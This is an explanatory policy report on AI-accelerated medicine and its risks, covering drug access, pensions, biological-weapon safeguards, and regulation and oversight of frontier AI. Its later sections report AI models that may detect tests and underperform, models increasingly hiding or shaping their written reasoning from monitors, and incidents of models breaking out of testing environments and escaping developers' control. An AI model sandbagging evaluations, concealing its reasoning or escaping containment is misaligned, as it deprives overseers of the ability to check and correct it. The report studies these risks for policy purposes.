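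The Pandemic Agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 contains a more direct model. Manufacturers that take part would reserve 20% of their vaccines and treatments for WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. Governments could ask for similar terms on AI-discovered drugs in return for public research money or patient data. They would have to agree on the terms before the drug existed, because a company with a finished cure has much less reason to accept them.

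### Pensions and retirement

If treatments did reach nearly everyone and also slowed ageing, pensions would come under strain. In a simple model, everyone starts work at 20, retires at age R and dies at age L, so the number of workers for each pensioner is:

(R − 20) / (L − R)

| Lifespan | Workers per pensioner if people retire at 65 | Retirement age that keeps the ratio at 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2.25 | 65 |
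| 95 | 1.5 | 72 |
| 150 | 0.53 | 110 |

People who lived to 150 and retired at 110 would have 40 years of retirement, twice as many as in the first row, but they would need to be fit enough to work for 90 years. Cures for single diseases would mostly add years after 80, when few people can work. Public health spending in OECD countries is already likely to grow by 1.5% of GDP by 2045, partly because of ageing and new technology, according to the OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025).

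Amodei expects AI to ease the problem by making people healthier and the economy more productive. He has been told that even half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year would transform the outlook for American pensions and health programmes. Raising the retirement age is politically harder. Denmark voted in 2025 to raise it to 70 by 2040, but France suspended an increase from 62 to 64 that had caused mass strikes.

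### Population

About 132.5 million babies will be born in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes, slightly more than twice the number of people who will die. If nobody died, the world's population would grow by about 1.6% a year, double today's rate but slower than in the late 1960s, when growth exceeded 2%.

Low birth rates would limit population growth. More than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population stable in the long run, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). That report put the world average at 2.3, but IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* puts it below the replacement level.

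If women had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before. At today's rate, about 4 billion people will be born in the next 30 years. The following 30-year periods would add 3 billion, 2.25 billion and so on, for a total of 16 billion births. Even if nobody died, the population would reach 17.5 billion after 90 years and eventually level off at about 24 billion. But medicine that kept people young might also let them have children for longer, which could raise the birth rate.

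The United Nations (2024) expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink slightly. One in four people already live in a country whose population has peaked. In those countries, longer healthy lives would slow the loss of workers.

### Rulers and owners who do not die

In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. Both men have removed or got around the term limits that would have ended their rule. Term limits are weakest in the countries that most need them, so longer lives would keep some dictators in power for longer.

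Death is less of a safeguard against dictatorship than it seems, though. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases. Coups, elections and popular revolts have removed many other dictators, and would still be possible if people aged more slowly.

Democracies have an easier remedy, because they can replace life appointments with fixed terms. American Supreme Court justices serve for life, and one appointed at 50 who never aged could serve for centuries. Universities and companies could limit terms too. Pierre Azoulay and other economists found that after a leading life scientist died early, outsiders published about 9% more papers in that scientist's field, which suggests powerful incumbents keep some new ideas out.

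Wealth is harder to limit, because it grows for as long as its owner lives. A fortune that earns 4% a year after inflation becomes 50 times larger in a century. Today heirs often divide a fortune when its owner dies, and many countries tax it then. Governments could tax large fortunes every year instead, but several European countries have tried such taxes and dropped them, partly because rich people moved their money abroad.

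## Preventing biological misuse

As more people gain access to AI that can design treatments, they will probably find more cures, but someone is also more likely to use it to make a biological weapon.

Biologists call knowledge that can be used for both medicine and harm "dual-use". To make some vaccines, for example, scientists have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by studying a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. An AI model without knowledge of venoms or dangerous germs would be little use to people working on them.

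*Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, argues that practical difficulty and a lack of expertise have so far prevented the worst misuse of biology. A capable model could weaken that protection by guiding someone through the laboratory work.

### How much AI helps

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without specialist training up to 13 hours to solve biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models alone often did even better, which suggests that the beginners were not using them as well as they could.

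The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them science students, and randomly gave half of them access to the best AI models of the time. The other half had only the internet. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, both groups had eight weeks to learn basic skills that virologists use, working with low-risk materials. Scientists judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

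*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group (four of 77 people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five of 76).

A trial this small can't rule out a useful effect. By the formula used to plan drug trials, it could reliably detect a difference only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Detecting a gain of that size in the share of people who finish everything would take about 1,600 people in each group.

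Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and superforecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. He also warned that such trials may understate what AI can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped the models spot what was going wrong. AI companies released four new leading models while the trial ran, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable.

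The trial didn't cover trained biologists, who have less to learn and are more plausible attackers. Righetti thinks researchers should start designing trials for them now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. In a planning exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026 with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet 0.37, but nobody produced a fully workable plan. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats such expert trials as the most relevant evidence, but notes that only Anthropic runs them and that outsiders can't repeat them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform. The paper concludes that AI already helps a lot with finding information, but that its help with the whole process of making a weapon is small and uncertain.

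Companies have usually added safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk at its 2025 launch as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Reflection ran a trial in which beginners wrote plans with help from its new Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial had few participants and one extreme result, so it is weak evidence that the models are safe.

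Anthropic's assessments of its own models are more worrying. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. It placed the model below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" (Anthropic, 2026). In September, it concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts. Anthropic gave outsiders early access to check some of the model's other risks, but has not published an outside assessment of the biological ones.

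On 10 September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The five cases don't prove that anyone meant harm, because research that could support a weapon is often ordinary medical research as well. But they suggest that companies should worry about trained scientists at least as much as beginners.

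### The viruses that AI designed

In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which Stanford scientists made 16 new viruses designed with an AI model trained on DNA (Weber, 2026, *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus*). The viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli*. The purpose is medical, since viruses that kill bacteria could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure (Kovac, *AI just created a virus not found in nature*).

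Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the AI-designed viruses are more than 90% similar to known ones. The scientists also used a model trained on data with no viruses that infect plants or animals. These precautions were largely voluntary. The model is open to everyone, and other researchers have already adapted it for other tasks.

US Senator Bernie Sanders responded on 10 August with a letter to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sanders (2026) warned that in the wrong hands such work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. He asked them to pause AI development and said he and his Senate colleagues would act if they did not.

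A pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would not have prevented the study, because none of them made the viruses or the model that designed them, and the scientists had first released their results in September 2025. Sanders's letter also relied on recent cases of AI systems escaping their makers' control, which a pause would address more directly. To prevent dangerous virus design, governments would need rules that also cover small, specialised models built by universities.

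### Filters and vetted access

Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but an AI classifier sends risky biology requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos has looser filters and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an access programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, that has enrolled its first participants. Only American organisations can use Mythos 5.1 so far, so most biologists in London or Nairobi have to use weaker models for the requests that Fable's classifier flags.

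American law does not require any of this. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, but a company can comply without filtering any answers. European Union law requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but lets them choose the methods. The physician Céline Gounder pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily in the five cases it disclosed (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Amodei wants Congress to require outside testing for biological weapons risk and other dangers.

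The filters also fail to block some dual-use information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting it despite the safeguards. If a company releases a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the model back.

### DNA orders and sensitive data

Someone who got past every AI filter would still need physical materials. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, many of which check orders for anything dangerous. This check does not depend on which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all.

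Most screening is voluntary. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

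The most obvious gap in DNA screening is that some suppliers don't do it. A law requiring it would cost careful suppliers little, since they already screen, and would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping it. That makes screening the easiest of these safeguards to justify requiring by law, but it would not be enough by itself. Pappas reports that Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that screening missed some toxic proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers quickly distributed software patches, which reduced the problem.

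Another proposal is to restrict access to data that could teach biological models to make viruses more dangerous. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues recommend this, with the tightest controls on the most sensitive data, much as only high-security laboratories may handle Ebola. But Allison Berke of the RAND research institute notes that it isn't known whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it or could work it out from data on viruses in general. If general data are enough, restricting a small part of them would achieve little.

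### The cost to researchers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. That month, an anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that people could not even ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. People who take the danger seriously also have complaints. NTI, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, heard from specialists it interviewed for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that safeguards often restrict beneficial research.

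If one biology request in a million is malicious, a filter that catches every malicious request but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would block about 10,000 harmless requests for every malicious one.

In August, Anthropic retrained its classifier and reported that 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable still blocks professional biology and drug development, and Anthropic said that biologists and chemists on its plan for scientists would stay limited to weaker models for now. They are missing a lot, because nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, a higher rate than with earlier Claude models.

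Anthropic replies that a mistake in this field could be catastrophic. It says the alternative to broad filters was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, which would have delayed its benefits to everyone. It expects vetted access to eventually solve the problem for professionals.

The anonymous biologist also doubts the danger, arguing that progress in biology depends on slow experiments that reasoning can't replace. Active Site's trial partly supports this, because few beginners finished the tasks with or without AI. But if experiments are the main limit, blocking AI's advice can't be delaying many cures either. Amodei thinks far more intelligence would speed up biology about tenfold, so he has reason to expect both large benefits and large dangers.

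The biologist's two complaints can be reconciled, because a cancer researcher already has a laboratory, trained staff and money, so good advice helps them far more than it helps someone with bad intentions and no equipment. This is a strong argument for quickly expanding vetted access, but a weaker one for removing the filters for everyone.

The biologist's other objection, that Anthropic justifies its restrictions with tests outsiders can't inspect, is harder to answer. The biologist found errors in one of Anthropic's public biology tests, including a question about a human organ that used mouse data. Publishing the more sensitive tests could spread dangerous information, but independent experts could check them in confidence. Anthropic would gain credibility if those experts agreed with its conclusions.

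### Whether defence can keep pace

Filters and screening may only delay an attack, since other developers eventually catch up. The anonymous biologist argues that American restrictions achieve little because Chinese models would offer the same abilities in under a year. But even that delay would be valuable if governments used it to prepare.

Vaccines are the best-known defence, and AI can design them quickly. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and testing, manufacturing and approval took the rest of the year. An attacker doesn't need a regulator's permission, so rules written for ordinary medicines slow only the defence. Amodei suggests that reforming medical approvals may help with biodefence. Governments could agree trial plans and reserve factories before an outbreak. Few laws require this,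 and in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

Early detection makes every other response easier. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means facing one-eighth as many cases. The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them, but WHO, which oversees the rules, cannot punish a government that does not comply. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

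Cleaner indoor air could slow an outbreak even before anyone has identified the germ. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect two others, 70% of infections happen in buildings with good filters or germ-killing lamps, and the equipment prevents 80% of those. Each person would then infect 0.88 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. If the disease spread twice as easily, each would infect 1.76 others, and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly than without the equipment. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings, but it is voluntary unless local rules adopt it.

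Unlike AI filters, cleaner air would also reduce flu and other natural infections, so the money would not be wasted if no attack ever came. But fitting air-cleaning equipment in a country's schools, hospitals and offices takes years, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. Governments that wait for proof that AI can help make a weapon will probably start installing it too late.

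## Oversight of the AI systems and the companies that build them

Superintelligence would bring cures only if it did what people intended and the people who controlled it had to answer to others. In December 2026, no country's laws ensured both.

Oversight of AI systems can fail even when oversight of the companies that build them succeeds, and vice versa. Suppose an AI system ran most of the world's drug laboratories. It would be dangerous if it pursued aims of its own, however good it was at biology. Even if it obeyed its owner perfectly, the owner could tell it to keep a cure from political opponents.

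In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses that suddenly appears in a data centre. The country might turn on people, or someone might use it to cause mass destruction or seize power permanently. He then wanted governments to start by making companies disclose how they test their models. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had decided that disclosure was no longer enough.

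The two essays imply four conditions for a good outcome: someone tests AI systems before release, someone can stop an unsafe one, no race pushes companies to cut corners, and no company or state gains permanent power.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue for preparing early. If AI fitted a century of progress into a decade, governments would have to make decisions ten times faster. At that speed, leaders in the Cuban missile crisis would have had about 31 hours instead of thirteen days. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could later help with many problems, but some decisions, such as who controls the first of these systems, would have to be made before that help was available.

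### Testing before release

Amodei wants governments to treat the most powerful models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. An American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified it, and the agency can ground it later. Under his proposal, outside experts would test each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

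Aviation also shows how much it matters who does the checking. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

The United States has no such system for AI. It has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed on 29 September. The name is misleading because the Accord also covers ordinary AI. On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

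The companies agreed to monitor their models, hire outside evaluators and have an independent committee of each board review the results. They first set dates on 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

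The auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets the accounting standards, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors. The Accord has no equivalent of either. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questions whether the outside evaluations that Anthropic already allows will amount to meaningful oversight.

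Even thorough tests reveal less about an AI model than about an aircraft, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Tests can also miss rare failures. If evaluators run 10,000 tests and see no serious failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, according to the rule of three used in drug trials. A model that handled 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. Evaluators can learn more by concentrating on the riskiest requests.

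Tests before release would also come too late for some accidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits that cover the development of models as well as the finished product.

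### The power to stop an unsafe model

American regulators have no general power to block the release of a dangerous model. The framework that Amodei's company published in June would give the government that power and let it fine companies a share of their worldwide revenue, with larger fines for repeat offences. To prevent abuse, Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers he identifies and add protections against political favouritism.

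In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would have let the government block unsafe AI models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. A House draft from June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

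None of these drafts had become law by December. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled by the day companies signed the Accord. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection soon afterwards blocked an AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

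State law fills part of the gap. California requires the largest developers to disclose their safety plans and tests and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law imposes similar duties. Neither law lets the state order a company to keep a dangerous model off the market.

The strongest law now in force is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations to train. These companies must reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply and order their models off the EU market. The Act does not require outside testing before release, but a voluntary code that most leading developers signed asks for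 outside evaluators in many cases.

| Rule, December 2026 | Legally binding? | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Auditors the companies hire, then a committee of each board | No penalty |
| California's law | Yes | State officials, mainly from the companies' own reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the model can lose access to the EU market |
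| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | No text yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Amodei's proposed American law | Would be | Outside evaluators and a government agency | Fines tied to worldwide revenue; the government could block a release |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $600 million in Europe but only $1 million per violation in California. Yet neither the European Commission nor any other foreign regulator can stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States and using it there.

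The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he wants the compact to include independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will promote the idea when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Three weeks before Burnham's proposal, governments jointly declared in Paris that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) labels the declaration a diplomatic statement, so it is not a treaty.

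### How well people can oversee today's models

The power to stop unsafe models is useful only if someone can tell which models are unsafe. That is getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and overseers read it for signs that a model plans to do something it shouldn't. The institute found that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to. Other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

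OpenAI relies partly on the same method. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it would monitor its models' written reasoning more thoroughly, restrict its test environments and watch the models' actions more closely (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The restricted environments should help even if the reasoning becomes less informative, because they don't depend on knowing what a model intends.

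Even if nobody can tell why an AI system recommended a molecule, doctors can still test it on patients in a randomised trial. This check becomes weaker if regulators accept AI predictions in place of trials, as Amodei hopes they eventually will. The case for shorter trials therefore depends on progress in overseeing AI. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring a different company's model or an ordinary experiment to confirm each important prediction.

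### The race between developers

Testing takes time, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Hugging Face break-in shows how this pressure can work. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about its models' security months before the break-in and that executives had asked for faster testing. The story appeared on the day OpenAI signed the Accord. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the same day OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent.

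Rules have to cover nearly every company, because one careless company can cancel much of the risk reduction achieved by the others. Suppose six companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 5.9% a year. If five cut their risk to 0.1%, the yearly chance falls to 1.5%, and the sixth company accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk. If all six made the same cut, the yearly chance would be 0.6%.

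Six American companies signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, and neither did any Chinese developer. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would agree on compatible safety tests, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to their adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and he hopes all of them eventually will. A large lead over China would give the coalition time to be careful. But China would have strong reason to hurry if it expected its rivals to gain a decisive military advantage, which Amodei compares to the advantage Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen. His plan would make the race among coalition members safer,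 but it could make the race with countries outside the coalition more dangerous.

Companies can slow down without a treaty, though doing so puts them at some disadvantage. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Its competitors had no obligation to pause. An agreement among all of them would be more useful, but competition law makes rivals wary of agreeing to hold back their products, so governments would have to permit or require it.

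### Who controls the systems

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could do these jobs, and a ruler who no longer needed people's cooperation would be much harder to remove. This could happen without an alignment failure, since the AI systems would be doing what their owner asked.

Amodei proposes banning governments from using fully autonomous weapons domestically, and he suggests that judges or a legal review panel might be able to switch off those used abroad. He would also stop government agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, because AI can infer intimate details from it. He would give anyone facing legal action by the government the right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

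He also worries about companies, including his own. He points out that the East India Company took on many of the powers of a state, and thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the company's directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the board. These arrangements are unusual for large companies, but both are private choices, and no law requires rivals to copy them.

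Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn reports that the British government then began to assess the consequences of losing the best American models. A hospital or laboratory abroad that depended on such a model could lose it because of a decision in Washington, made by officials whom patients there could not vote out.

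The government's AI task force is a small group of political appointees. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If the task force gained the power to block models, courts would need to be able to overrule it. Otherwise, whoever was in office could use a power meant to restrain AI companies to control them.

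### Would licensing slow the cures?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, says that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. Sacks expects models to wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moves ahead. He also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to win rules that only large companies could afford to follow. He says that he and his allies think advanced AI is too powerful to centralise, while Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute.

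How much a queue for testing would delay medicine depends on whether companies could build the next model in the meantime. If they could, three months of testing would delay every discovery by about three months, which is about 3% of the seven and a half years that a drug typically spends in trials. If each model had to pass before it could help build the next one, the delay would reach 15 months over five generations of models. Most of the rules that Amodei regards as a threat to medical progress are medical ones.

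Amodei responds to the concern about regulatory capture by exempting smaller competitors from his proposed rules. The rules would apply only to models above the same training threshold as the EU's, and only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A start-up with a new drug-discovery model would be exempt, but so would the kind of small specialised model that scientists have used to design viruses.

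Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. Regulated markets can stay competitive, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, which already only a few companies can afford. Kahn also notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's, but labelling does not slow anyone's research, so this does little to answer Sacks. Kahn's more relevant example is that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear materials.

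Sacks has a better case on whether officials would choose the right tests. Amodei admits that rules written too early can miss the real danger. He says that with Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turned out to matter little could easily take up 95% of the effort. He concludes that lawmakers should keep the rules narrow and update them often. Congress rarely updates laws quickly, so an agency would have to do it, which would give the agency more of the discretion Sacks fears.

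### The case for a prohibition

Other critics think testing is far too weak a response. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of American adults thought that AI beyond human ability should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built.

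The signatories would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do. A superintelligence that went wrong could harm people who never agreed to use it. The ban would not cover many medical tools, including AlphaFold, because they are not superintelligent. It might also allow Amodei's powerful AI, though that would be a borderline case.

One objection to a ban is that it would not hold. In January, Amodei called stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable" because if one company stopped, others would carry on, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian governments would not. Supporters of a ban reply that advanced AI is easier to police than most technologies, because only a handful of companies can make the best chips and the largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and check how they were being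 used if governments let them in. In October 2026, a new movement called Team Human began campaigning for an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Amodei has since moved closer to the critics. By September he was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development of the strongest models. He also writes that future systems may resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter controls than he now proposes. He still disagrees with the signatories, because he would let development continue until tests showed an unacceptable danger, while they would stop it until scientists agreed it was safe.

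Another objection is that the ban might never end. The Statement does not define a scientific consensus, so a few opponents could argue indefinitely that none existed. Sick people would suffer much of the harm from waiting. A workable version would need to specify what evidence would end the ban, such as a record of weaker models behaving as intended when they could have misbehaved undetected. No such test is widely accepted yet, and the British institute's findings suggest that designing one is getting harder.

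### Whether company promises are enough

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers the voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions open. Voluntary rules can start quickly and are easy to correct. The companies went from a one-page agreement to fixed dates in just over two months, while Congress passed nothing.

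A company can abandon a voluntary rule as easily as it can correct it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but dissolved the team within a year. ARI and its allies wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues more moderately that the Accord can succeed if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it up. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the Accord as a start, and its text mentions possible future laws.

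The government has preferred cooperation so far. In June, Trump signed an order that told agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on security, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. The order is therefore unlikely to burden them much, though it is not necessarily weak.

Courts can enforce some obligations even without new laws. A legal group has brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its models acted on their own. If the group wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its models. American consumer law also lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that mislead the public, though Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies to deal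 with misuse of AI.

Lawsuits deter harms that a company could afford to pay for. American regulators value a life at about $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. At that value, compensation for about 115,000 deaths would equal Anthropic's entire $1.5 trillion stock market value. If a catastrophe killed more people than that, the company could not cover the damage, and its owners would lose no more from a hundred million deaths than from a few hundred thousand.

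## Whether delaying superintelligence costs more lives than it saves

About 63.6 million people will die in 2026. If superintelligence could end all death on the day it arrived, each year of delay would lead to about that many deaths. But launching it too early could cause far more deaths, because a superintelligence that people could not control might kill everyone. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of that risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths. By this simple count, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

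Nick Bostrom, who warned about this danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published a much more detailed calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in February 2026. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who is considering surgery that could also kill them.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, they would have 1,400 years, which is the average if everyone kept a healthy young adult's risk of death. The catastrophe probability, x, is the assumed chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises people's average remaining life if:

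(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years of life, compared with 40 without a launch, the limit would be 33%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, the limits would rise from 97% to 98.6% and from 33% to 66.7%.

The calculation takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, human extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. An impersonal view also counts the people who would never be born, which makes extinction far worse. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work.

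### How long to wait

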